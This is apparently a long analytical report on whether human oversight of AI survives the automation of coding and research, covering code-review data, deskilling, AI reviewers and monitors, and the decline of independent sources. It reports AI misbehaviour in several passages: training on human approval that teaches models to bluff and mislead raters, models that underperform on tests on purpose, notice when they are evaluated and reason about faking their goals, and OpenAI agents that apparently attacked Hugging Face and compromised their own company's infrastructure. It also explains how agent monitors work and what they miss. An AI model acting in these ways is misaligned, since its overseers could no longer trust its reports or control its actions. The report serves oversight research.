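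In January 2026, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, complained in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence on this subject depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Anthropic later let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examine internal data and interview staff. METR concluded in a November report that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

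However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would show competitors how to speed up. That is a serious reason, but the redactions leave the public with METR's conclusion and little of the evidence for it.

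### Twice as many changes to review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how AI use affects code review. It followed 802 developers through 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026 at a mid-sized software firm that uses AI heavily but doesn't develop frontier models. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told staff to double their merged pull requests within a year with the help of AI. The firm paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools.

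Developers reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use the tools with the change among coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that the tools raised output by about 46%, and the rest of the increase reflects changes across the whole firm. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

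Reviewers could not keep up at one firm, where the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Pull requests per human reviewer doubled, and the firm used AI reviewers to make up most of the difference.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
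| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. This looks more like a shortage of time than a loss of skill or attention. The result for the code is similar, though, because people commented on about two in five changes before and about one in five afterwards. An approval without comment doesn't show how carefully the reviewer read the change, or whether they read it at all.

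Reviewers did not go easier on AI-labelled pull requests in a study by He and colleagues. These pull requests were as likely to get a human review as others of similar size by the same author in the same month, received about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer to merge after the review began. However, this comparison can't detect a decline in review quality that affects all code alike, and by the end of the study about 90% of pull requests carried the AI label.

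Evidence from publicly visible code is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the typical rate for those with a trace was 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for it. Developers who run fleets of agents got a human review for about half of their pull requests in early 2024. By the end of the study period, the rate was below 30%, or about 40% among projects that stayed active throughout.

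Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments than human ones. Both findings can be true if AI's changes are longer, since a longer change can attract more comments in total but fewer per line. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written by a person together with AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code they were changing got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, although a newcomer's work would normally deserve closer review.

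### Why flat rates don't settle the question

The firm's merge rate and the share of its pull requests that were reverts both fell slightly. This could mean that AI doubled output without harming quality, but worse code combined with weaker checking could produce the same figures.

The merge rate measures the share of pull requests that reviewers accept, so it stays high when they become lenient. Reverts are more informative, because bad code that gets through review should cause trouble later. But somebody has to notice the trouble and trace it to a particular change, and people who understand the code less well will probably do this less often. If AI tripled the number of pull requests and one in ten still had a serious fault, the number of serious faults would also triple.

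| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Serious faults | 100 | 300 |
| Faults that reviewers catch and refuse | 60 | 120 |
| Faults that merge | 40 | 180 |
| Faults that someone later traces and reverts | 20 | 60 |
| Faults still in the code | 20 | 120 |

The merge rate rises from 94% to 96%, and reverts are 2% of pull requests in both columns. Yet the number of faults left in the code grows sixfold, partly because reviewers catch 40% of faults instead of 60% and engineers later trace a third of the rest instead of half. If both groups had stayed as good as before, 60 faults would remain instead of 120, the merge rate would be 94%, and reverts would still be 2%. A manager couldn't tell from these two rates whether reviewers and engineers had become worse at finding faults.

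He and colleagues also found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. That counts against the more pessimistic interpretation, though the researchers call the link between changes and fixes coarse because they couldn't see which files each fix touched. Bug-fix pull requests grew faster than pull requests in general (2.6 times against 1.8 times), but the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. They conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but that slower damage remains possible. Planting faults in pull requests, as is done with weapons in airport X-rays, would measure the catch rate directly, but the researchers didn't do this.

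### Whether engineers can tell how they are doing

In a 2025 METR trial, experienced open-source developers were 19% slower when they used AI but believed it had made them faster. The slowdown itself is out of date. He et al. found that gains from AI grew over months of use and were much larger in newer code (44%) than in code from before 2022 (12%, which could be due to chance). The developers in METR's trial worked on mature projects with early-2025 tools, so they had little of either advantage. METR also later found that Anthropic's work has sped up.

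The misjudgement matters more for oversight than the slowdown does, because it may well last longer. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's latest model as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because of METR's research. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and judged that a staff survey in it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and noted that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

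Some developers misjudge how fast they work even though they could time themselves. They have no comparable way to check what share of an AI's errors they notice, so there is little reason to expect them to judge that more accurately.

Some of Anthropic's staff describe a loss of understanding. One said they hadn't written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks, "and I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". That person's work presumably looked fine until the breakdown, much as the accountants' work did until their software disappeared. The company chose these quotations, and they don't measure anyone's skill, but they show that some of the people supervising Claude know they have lost track of the work.

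A third employee described how colleagues used to ask each other for small favours, such as help in getting a script to run, which kept them aware of each other's work. The employee said Claude is faster, but each request to it is "a lost bid for human collaboration". At OpenAI, posts to a main internal channel for technical help have declined, and fewer people have come to teams' help sessions. One team has stopped its sessions to work on improving its systems instead. This removes a bottleneck, as OpenAI says, but the requests were also an independent source of doubt, because a colleague who helps with a script may also ask why the experiment works that way.

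### When users step in less often

People who watch an agent at work can interrupt it, correct it or take over. Anthropic reports that its staff have done this less and less over the past year, even on the most complex and open-ended tasks, and cites the decline as evidence that Claude writes working code. The models improved a great deal, which probably explains much of the decline. But Mitchell and colleagues' warning about reviewers who disagree less often applies here too.

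The same problem affects the company's measure of success. A Claude model reads the record of each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But a session also counts as a success if the agent makes a subtle error that both the user and the judging model miss. The success rate would therefore rise if users caught a smaller share of errors.

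OpenAI's figures suggest that people there still step in often. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. An AI classifier judged the success of these tasks too, though OpenAI included only those whose outcome the classifier could determine. The figure shows that the agents still needed steering on long tasks, but it doesn't measure how often they needed it and nobody noticed.

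Supervisors also have more to watch. OpenAI says that more of its researchers now run four or more agents at once. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, borrows the idea of "span of control" from management, where it means the number of workers one manager can handle. The paper calls it crucial to establish how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. That number should depend on the task, because a person can run the tests on ten small programs in the time it takes to judge one open-ended piece of research.

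### Training a model to win approval

Reviewers can miss ordinary mistakes, and training can make mistakes harder to see. Developers have long trained language models partly on human judgement, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A person compares two answers and picks the one they think is better, and training then makes answers like it more likely. The method rewards whatever people approve of, so it reliably rewards right answers only when people can tell which answers are right.

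Suppose a model can solve 50 of 100 problems, and raters approve 90% of its correct answers. On the other 50, it might report that it has no solution, which raters approve 10% of the time, or present a polished wrong answer, which they approve 50% of the time because they don't spot the flaw.

- If it admits failure, raters approve 45 + 5 = 50 answers.
- If it bluffs, they approve 45 + 25 = 70 answers.

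Training pushes the model towards bluffing even though it still solves only 50 problems. This can happen without anyone intending it or the model planning to deceive anybody. The reward for bluffing depends on the raters' skill. If their judgement weakened until they approved 80% of the polished wrong answers, bluffing would earn 85 approvals. A decline in human skill would therefore also make the model's errors more persuasive.

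*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which training on human approval made a model better at convincing people that its answers were right, but no better at getting them right. The experiment tested older models with particular tasks and raters, so it shows that this effect can occur, but not how strong it is in today's systems.

Tomašev and colleagues point to recent experimental findings that leading models can deliberately do worse on a test, tell when they are being evaluated, and reason about pretending to have the goals their trainers want. They stress that researchers observed this in controlled settings, and they think most current agents have no hidden agenda. But these abilities would weaken any check that relies on how a model behaves while people are watching.

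Developers can rely less on human approval by rewarding results that a computer can verify, such as a program that passes its tests. Human raters' blind spots then no longer affect the rewards for those tasks, though a model may learn to exploit gaps in the tests. This method also does little for work that has no agreed test, which includes much of what researchers want help with.

### Using AI to judge AI

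The strongest reply to this worry is that people can use AI to help them check AI's work, and this help improves as AI does. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that let people supervise AI on work too long or difficult for them to judge unaided. For example, one AI system might look for flaws in another's output, break a long task into pieces that a person can follow, or write tests.

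The reply rests on the fact that confirming a fault is often easier than finding one. A reviewer reading 2,000 new lines of code may never notice that one lacks an "await". If an AI reviewer flags that line because the program won't wait there, she can run the code and check. The experiments with radiologists suggested something similar, since experienced readers dealt fairly well with what the AI had marked and badly with what it had left unmarked. A second AI that marks the first one's errors leaves people with the easier job of confirming them. It also doesn't get bored after half an hour, and it can read every change when people have time for only some of them.

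Deskilling then matters less, because judging a specific objection takes less skill than finding the problem oneself. If the reply is right, a reviewer can lose quite a lot of skill and still catch more errors with the AI than she ever caught alone.

Some evidence suggests that AI reviewers can catch bugs that engineers miss. Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they merge. When the company applied the tool to its past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. All of those bugs had reached the public, so the company's engineers had missed them. The result doesn't include how many false alarms the tool would have raised, and an engineer who has to dismiss 50 false alarms for every real bug might start to dismiss real ones. The test also covered only bugs that had already caused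 incidents, which may be easier to recognise than those still hidden.

An AI reviewer that catches a third of the bugs people miss is useful as long as people keep catching what they caught before. If engineers catch 60 of 100 bugs, 40 remain, and the AI reviewer reduces that to about 27. But if the engineers relax because the AI has already reviewed the code, and catch only 40, then 60 remain and the AI removes 20. That leaves 40, as many as before the company installed it. The AI reviewer in this example helps only while engineers catch more than 40% of the bugs themselves. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes with a comment from a person nearly halved as AI review spread, though this share doesn't measure how many bugs people caught, and the growth in workload could explain the fall.

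### Whether the helper makes the same mistakes

The arithmetic also assumes that the AI reviewer finds bugs as well in AI-written code as in code that people wrote. Anthropic's past bugs came from its engineers, as the company notes when it says that Claude catches mistakes they missed. Claude now writes most of the code and is also the automated reviewer. Two copies of a model, or two models with similar training, may misunderstand the same library in the same way. If the reviewer therefore caught a sixth of the remaining bugs instead of a third, about 33 of the 40 would remain instead of 27.

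An AI reviewer can be useful without being fully independent of the model that wrote the work, just as a human colleague with similar training can. A model may catch its own slip on a second reading, and a reviewer with different instructions looks for different things. Companies could test how independent their reviewers are by planting the kinds of faults the writing model makes and comparing how many are caught by another model from the same company, another company's model and a person. For now, the finding that AI review would have caught about a third of old bugs is weak evidence about new ones.

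The same question arises in Anthropic's experiment comparing its models' research judgement with that of its staff. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had made a detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Anthropic's best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

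To check for bias, the company repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the judge preferred the models' choices only about 20% of the time. This makes it unlikely that the judge simply favours AI models. But the judge and the models could still share the same errors about what good research looks like, which only a person or an unrelated model could detect.

Monitoring agents relies even more heavily on AI. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and an online monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, which would be some 21,000 of that month's billion decisions. Another system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, of which roughly 50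 reached a person.

No company could have people read the work of 30,000 agents, so some arrangement like this is unavoidable. But the low number of blocked actions is as ambiguous as any log of caught errors. The 50 cases show how good the monitor is at raising alarms. To see what it misses, people would need to check a sample of the transcripts it passed as harmless. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track whether their ability to oversee AI research is keeping pace with its automation. Anthropic has also said it will bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to its own staff's (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). These evaluators would at least have no stake in the work they examine.

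### Research by agents, judged two ways

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents worked on scalable oversight, studying whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, as people may one day have to do. The researchers judged each supervision method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak model's own score and the score the strong model reached after training on correct answers. If those scores were 60% and 90%, for example, a method that closed half the gap would score 75%.

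Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using roughly $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses, ran the tests and shared findings with each other. In the example above, the people would have reached 67% and the agents 89%.

This is the most impressive result for the view that AI can help people oversee AI, but Anthropic acknowledges that the method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models and that people chose the problem and designed the scoring. The scoring made the agents' work easy to check, because the researchers had the correct answers and could see how much of the gap each idea had closed without following the reasoning behind it. People supervising a system stronger than themselves on a real problem wouldn't have those answers.

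Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed that advantage. They gave agents research questions from unpublished papers, and the agents did all of the engineering. The researchers who had written those papers judged the two results and rejected both. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, and researchers may be hard on rivals to their own work. But the contrast with Anthropic's experiment fits a distinction that Tomašev and colleagues draw between tasks whose results are easy to verify and tasks, such as open-ended research, that need extensive human oversight or a lot of trust.

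The authors could make an informed judgment because they had worked on the same questions themselves. Researchers at AI companies can do the same today for much of what their agents produce, but Bainbridge's warning about later generations applies to them too.

### How long a fault stays hidden

Many software faults show up quickly. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access and little more than some text about the problem, and in about two hours Claude found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take a person two to three days. Such quick, obvious failures protect people even when they no longer follow the code, as long as they or their tools can still repair it.

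Faults that don't crash anything take longer to notice. A change can make code harder to maintain, or leave a security hole that nobody has yet attacked, without showing up in any of the short-term measures that He and colleagues had. A flaw in how a company trains or tests a model might show only in the model's behaviour, possibly after that model has helped to build the next one. Anthropic describes a future in which rare misalignment compounds as models build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood". It also says people might be unable to build the tools to detect this. That is close to the strong version of the worry, in which the harm removes the signs of itself, but Anthropic presents it as one possible future and says in the same piece that models might turn out to be aligned and capable enough to solve the problem.

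In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack before OpenAI discovered that its own AI agents had probably carried it out. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July, when it also discovered that they had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that it used for training, then restored it with heavy restrictions.

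## Question sites, encyclopedias and search when people ask AI instead

Hugging Face could disclose the attack on its systems without relying on anyone at OpenAI to notice what the agents had done. Independent sources help in everyday life too. A patient who knows no pharmacology can still catch a chatbot's wrong dose if the leaflet in the box gives a different number. She doesn't have to know which number is right, only that she should ask a pharmacist. People need less skill to oversee an AI system when they can compare its answers with other sources, and more if those sources disappear, go unread or start to copy the AI.

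### Why a copied second opinion is worth less

Suppose someone puts yes-or-no questions to two sources, each wrong 5% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 5% of 5% of the questions, or 0.25%. Now suppose the second source copies 60% of its answers from the first. Both are then wrong on 5% of the copied answers, which is 3% of all questions, and on 0.25% of the rest, which is another 0.1%. The total is 3.1%, about twelve times the rate when their mistakes are independent.

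| Out of 10,000 questions | Independent sources | Second source copies 60% |
|---|---|---|
| First source wrong | 500 | 500 |
| Second source wrong | 500 | 500 |
| The two disagree | 950 | 380 |
| Both wrong | 25 | 310 |
| First source's errors that the second contradicts | 475 | 190 |

Copying has not made the second source less accurate, so a person who tested each source separately would find nothing wrong. The two also disagree less often now, which people could easily mistake for a sign that both have improved.

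An independent source doesn't need to be very accurate to be useful. If one source were wrong 5% of the time and a second were wrong 20% of the time but copied nothing from the first, both would be wrong on only 1% of questions. But they would disagree on 23% of questions, and someone would have to look into all of them. Real sources were never fully independent, since encyclopedias and textbooks repeated each other's mistakes long before AI. The 0.25% figure for two sources that are each wrong 5% of the time is therefore a best case.

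### Questions on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. According to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), people asked 969 new questions there in September 2026, down from 109,120 in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, and 207,169 in March 2014, the site's busiest month. These counts leave out deleted questions, and there has been more time to delete questions from older months, so the true fall is probably steeper.

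Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, examined more than two million questions to see which kinds had declined. Three years after ChatGPT's release, there were about 80% fewer questions about 30 programming languages than the earlier trend predicted. Among questions about Python, the most common language, the share of basic questions fell from about a third to 6.7%, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. Easy questions disappeared mainly from topics that programmers had already discussed at length, which also gave AI models the most text to learn from.

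This is partly reassuring, because AI is probably most reliable on easy, well-covered questions, where people have less need of a second source. But advanced questions grew only as a share of the total, which fell so much that the site almost certainly receives fewer hard questions than it used to. Han and colleagues also had an AI model sort the questions by difficulty. Four human judges rated 324 questions, and the researchers checked the model against only the 124 on which all four agreed, so the check left out the questions that people found hardest to classify.

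The first careful estimate of ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow is now mainly of historical interest. In *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less capable at the time. If programmers had been asking less for some unrelated reason, posts on the other sites should have fallen too. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by 16% relative to the others. The version they published in 2024 put the fall at 25%.

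They also pointed out that people talk to a chatbot in private. If it gives a wrong answer, nobody else is there to correct it, whereas a stranger can correct a wrong answer on a public forum, and people who find the page later can see the correction.

ChatGPT reduced the number of questions on Stack Overflow but had no effect on Reddit, a general discussion site, according to a 2024 study by Burtch and colleagues summarised in *Beyond Code* (2025). Han and colleagues conclude that AI is displacing the shared production of knowledge rather than online conversation.

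### Readers who stop at the summary

People may not open other sources even when they are available. Google now often places an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above its search results. Agarwal and Sen, in *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, tested the effect of these summaries on more than 1,000 people who installed a browser extension. The extension left the summaries in place for some people, chosen at random, and removed them for the others. The researchers tracked both groups' searches for two weeks in early 2026, according to their account in ProMarket. When a summary appeared, clicks on ordinary search results fell by 39.8%, and searches without any click rose by 34.5%. The summaries did not make people more satisfied with their searches.

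Older data show how rarely people check a summary against its sources. The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* describes a study of nearly 69,000 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. On pages with a summary, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits and on a source cited in the summary in 1%. On pages without a summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports the same percentages but notes that these observations can't show that the summaries caused the difference. Google may show summaries mostly for questions that people would have answered without clicking. The randomised experiment rules out that explanation for the fall in clicks.

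People sometimes leave a search without clicking because the results page already answered their question. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Microsoft employees, calls this "good abandonment". For searches without a click, its method of telling successful searches from failed ones scores 68% on a measure where guessing would score 50%. Satisfaction is the wrong test of whether people notice errors, though, because someone who believes a wrong summary also leaves without clicking.

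If 10,000 people read the same wrong summary and open its sources at the rate in the 2025 data, about 100 will see the original. One of them might notice the mistake and report it, so even rare checking has some value. But the report would come too late for most of the other 9,900.

People may value sources more than they use them. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey of about 30,900 developers, covered in ITmedia's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」*, 78.7% said clear sources were important when they judged an AI system's code or technical answers. This doesn't contradict the figure for Google users, because developers are more sceptical than the average Google user and checking code matters more to them.

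### Wikipedia's missing readers

Wikipedia's readership has fallen less sharply than the number of questions asked on Stack Overflow. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that people had viewed its pages about 8% less in recent months than in the same months of 2024, according to the Pew Research Center. The foundation blamed AI chatbots and search summaries.

Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* explains that bots had hidden an 8% fall in Wikipedia's human traffic. In May 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation saw a surge of visits from Brazil, which turned out to come from bots designed to look like people. The fall became visible once the foundation improved its bot detection.

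The Wikimedia Foundation warns that with fewer visits to Wikipedia, fewer volunteers may improve the articles and fewer people may donate, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. Volunteers also correct mistakes, so an article with fewer readers could keep its errors for longer.

### Text that AI has already written

A source can also remain active but stop being independent of AI, as the second source in the example did. If an editor copies a fact from a chatbot into an article, a reader who later checks the chatbot against that article will find that they agree. Stack Overflow banned AI-generated answers within days of ChatGPT's release, but Han and colleagues note that it enforced the ban imperfectly.

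Researchers can estimate how much text is AI-written by checking whether words that language models use more than people do became more common after ChatGPT came out. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) tracks such words on the network of question sites that includes Stack Overflow. This method works better for large collections of text than for single answers, because many people use those words too, and some may have picked them up from reading AI text.

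Its bigger weakness here is that it measures wording, whereas the two-source example depends on where the facts came from. A nurse who describes her own observation and asks an AI to tidy the grammar is still an independent source, even if the result is full of words that AI often uses. But if a student gets a false date from a chatbot and rewrites the sentence herself, counting AI words won't detect the copy. Measuring AI vocabulary could therefore overestimate or underestimate the share that the example puts at 60%.

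Even if people copied nothing, they could lose independent sources by all consulting the same system. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model AI systems that gather people's beliefs and feed a summary back to them. When one global system replaces several specialised ones, people learn less well about at least one subject. This is a mathematical result about an idealised society, but it gives a reason to want several AI systems with different training, and to be cautious about using one AI model to check another, as software companies do.

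### How shared knowledge could collapse

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, use an economic model to show how good AI advice could reduce what a whole community knows. Nobody in the model is lazy or deceived. Each person decides how much effort to put into learning by comparing the cost of the effort with the better decisions it allows. The result depends on these assumptions:

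- A good decision requires general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. Knowing the case is worth nothing without the general knowledge.
- People who study their own case also add a little to the general knowledge that their community shares. They don't count this when deciding how hard to study, because almost all the benefit goes to others. A programmer who fixes a rare bug gains from the fix, while a public explanation of it mainly helps strangers.
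- General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.
- AI gives good advice about the particular case and adds nothing to general knowledge.

The model measures general knowledge as precision, a number that rises as uncertainty falls. In simplified notation:

Next period's knowledge = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ (K + C) + D)

K is today's knowledge, C is the knowledge people add by studying, and D is the uncertainty added as the world changes. If K = 4, C = 1 and D = 0.05, studying raises knowledge to 5, which is an uncertainty of 1/5, or 0.20. Change then raises uncertainty to 0.25, which brings knowledge back to 4, so studying replaces exactly what goes out of date.

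If AI advice leads people to study half as much, C is 0.5, and knowledge drops to about 3.7 after one period. It would settle at about 2.9 if people kept studying at that rate. In the model, though, people study even less as general knowledge falls, because studying their own case then benefits them less.

Whether this stops depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls, which economists call the elasticity of effort. If the elasticity is below four, knowledge shrinks as AI becomes more accurate but never reaches zero. Above four, knowledge can collapse to zero. With moderately accurate AI, that happens only in communities that start with too little knowledge, but once AI is accurate enough, it happens in every community. An elasticity of four is high, since a 10% drop in the reward for studying would cut effort by about a third.

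Better AI can therefore leave people worse off, because advice about a specific case is useless to someone who lacks the general knowledge to apply it. According to the Stone Center's summary of the work, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), the model supports a temporary moratorium on AI agents in a community whose knowledge has fallen too low, while people rebuild it, followed by a permanent limit on the accuracy of the agents' advice. Better sharing of what people learn, through forums and professional networks, helps in every version of the model.

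*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured the elasticity on which collapse depends, that AI may well produce general knowledge, and that governments would never adopt the remedy. The first objection is the most damaging, because without that number the model can't show whether collapse is likely or impossible. Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer the second. General knowledge no longer falls to zero when they let AI generate some of it, but more accurate AI advice still reduces it. They accept that AI can create real novelty where a computer can verify the result, as in formal proofs.

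Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that each generation in the model lives for only one period, whereas real generations overlap and older people can pass on what they know. This overlap would probably slow a collapse, but only while younger people want to learn from older ones.

The model gives a reason why independent sources might shrink, but it doesn't show whether people would then fail to notice an AI's errors. It assumes that people know exactly how accurate the AI is and give its advice the right weight, so they can't be fooled by it. The fall in Stack Overflow questions fits the model but doesn't confirm it, because programmers who post less in public may still be learning as much in private.

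### A change of habit or a loss of knowledge

Stack Overflow was declining well before ChatGPT, as Poleg points out in *Questions Humans Still Ask*. According to yearly counts from PPC Land, questions fell by 39% between 2016 and 2022, from about 2.18 million to 1.34 million, and then by 92% in the three years to 2025, to about 109,000. Many people found the site unwelcoming. In one sample of 968 posts by new users, 49% ran into obstacles such as closed questions or no reply. AI probably turned a slow decline into a rapid one, but some of those users might have left for any alternative that treated them more politely.

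Stack Overflow's head of community, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), says that critics confuse a change in how people reach knowledge with the knowledge disappearing. The archive still holds about 24 million questions and 36 million answers. AI models trained on it bring those answers to people who would never have searched the site, and some AI tools link to their sources. A large share of the missing questions may also have been repeats of questions already answered. This is a fair reply about old knowledge, but the archive doesn't cover newly released software.

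Most Wikipedia readers never edit, so an 8% fall in visits could leave the articles just as good. The Wikimedia Foundation's fear of losing volunteers is reasonable, but the fall in visits doesn't show that this has happened.

Settling these disagreements would take data other than visits and question counts. For programming, researchers could pick software libraries with major releases before and after 2022, and measure how long a correct explanation of each common problem took to appear anywhere in public. If the delay has not grown, programmers have only moved their explanations elsewhere. For Wikipedia, which keeps a record of every edit, they could compare how long mistakes survive in articles that lost many readers and in similar articles that did not.

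Researchers could use Agarwal and Sen's extension to measure how many people still find out when a search summary is wrong. It already changes what people see on the results page, so it could show some volunteers a summary containing a harmless mistake. The researchers would ask them about the subject later and then correct them.

To measure contamination, researchers could collect specific mistakes that AI models make and look for them in articles and forum answers written before and after November 2022. They would exclude mistakes that were already on the web, because the models may have learned them there. If the remaining mistakes become more common in text that people present as their own, the sources are copying the AI's errors, even if the wording looks human.

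## How fast skill fades and how fast errors surface

An AI system's mistakes stay hidden for longer when other sources copy them. Independent sources help people partly because they make mistakes surface sooner. How soon mistakes need to surface depends on how quickly people who rely on the system lose the ability to recognise and repair them.

### A model of decay and surfacing time

Imagine a team that reviews the output of an AI system and at first catches 80% of its errors. As the reviewers come to rely on the system, their catch rate falls towards a floor of 20%, which represents errors so glaring that anyone would notice them. The fall is quick at first and then slows down:

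Catch rate after t months = 20% + 60% × e^(−t/T)

Here e is about 2.718, and T is the time constant, which sets the speed of the fall. After T months the reviewers have lost about 63% of what they can lose, and after 3T months about 95%. In this example, T is 24 months and the system makes 100 errors a month.

Every escaped error comes to light L months later, so the errors that surface today show how well the reviewers worked L months ago. Suppose their managers would order retraining on learning that the catch rate had dropped to 70%. The reviewers reach that level after 4.4 months, but the managers find out L months after that, when the rate is lower still:

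Catch rate when the warning arrives = 20% + 50% × e^(−L/T)

The outcome therefore depends on how L compares with T. If the AI system pays suppliers' invoices, an error might surface after a month, when an underpaid supplier complains. If it specifies rust protection for steel bridges, an error might surface after ten years, when a bridge rusts early.

| | Invoices (L = 1 month) | Bridges (L = 10 years) |
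|---|---|---|
| Warning reaches the managers | After 5 months | After 124 months |
| Catch rate by then | 68% | 20% |
| Errors that have escaped | 141 | 8,518 |
| Errors that have surfaced | 110 | 110 |
| Errors still hidden | 31 | 8,408 |

Both sets of managers learn that 110 errors have surfaced and that reviewers had been catching 70%. In the invoice office, retraining can start while the reviewers still catch two errors in three, but the bridge reviewers have been near their lowest catch rate for years. They would struggle to work out which bridges have the wrong coating, and they would have missed about 2,500 errors even if their skill had never faded. With a surfacing time of two years, the catch rate would be 38% when the warning arrived.

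Among other things, the model leaves out that real errors surface after different delays and that a small office might not recognise the warning. With five errors a month, its managers would need many months of records to tell an average of one escaped error a month from one and a half, which adds to the delay.

Retraining also takes time, and Gan and Gan calculate how much spare skill an organisation needs to cover it. If people lose 10% of their skill each period and new training starts to help after four periods, the organisation must begin with about 1.37 times the skill it requires. Those periods are counted from when somebody recognises that the automatic checker has failed. If the failure goes unnoticed for ten periods first, then by the same arithmetic the organisation must begin with 3.9 times the skill it requires.

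### How quickly unused skill fades

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results from studies in which people learned a task, stopped doing it, and later took a test. On average, people scored 0.95 standard deviations lower the second time. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after the break did worse than about 83% of the group had done right after training.

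People lost more skill on mental tasks (1.15) than on physical ones (0.75), and about three times as much when researchers measured accuracy rather than speed. That is discouraging for oversight, since checking AI output is a mental task that depends on accuracy.

The results don't give a usable value of T, though. The loss was about 1.0 after one to seven days, 0.65 after one to three months, and about 1.3 after more than a year, and the last figure rests on only three results. The loss was smaller at one to three months because different studies tested different tasks after different intervals, not because skill returned. Also, 88% of the results came from laboratories.

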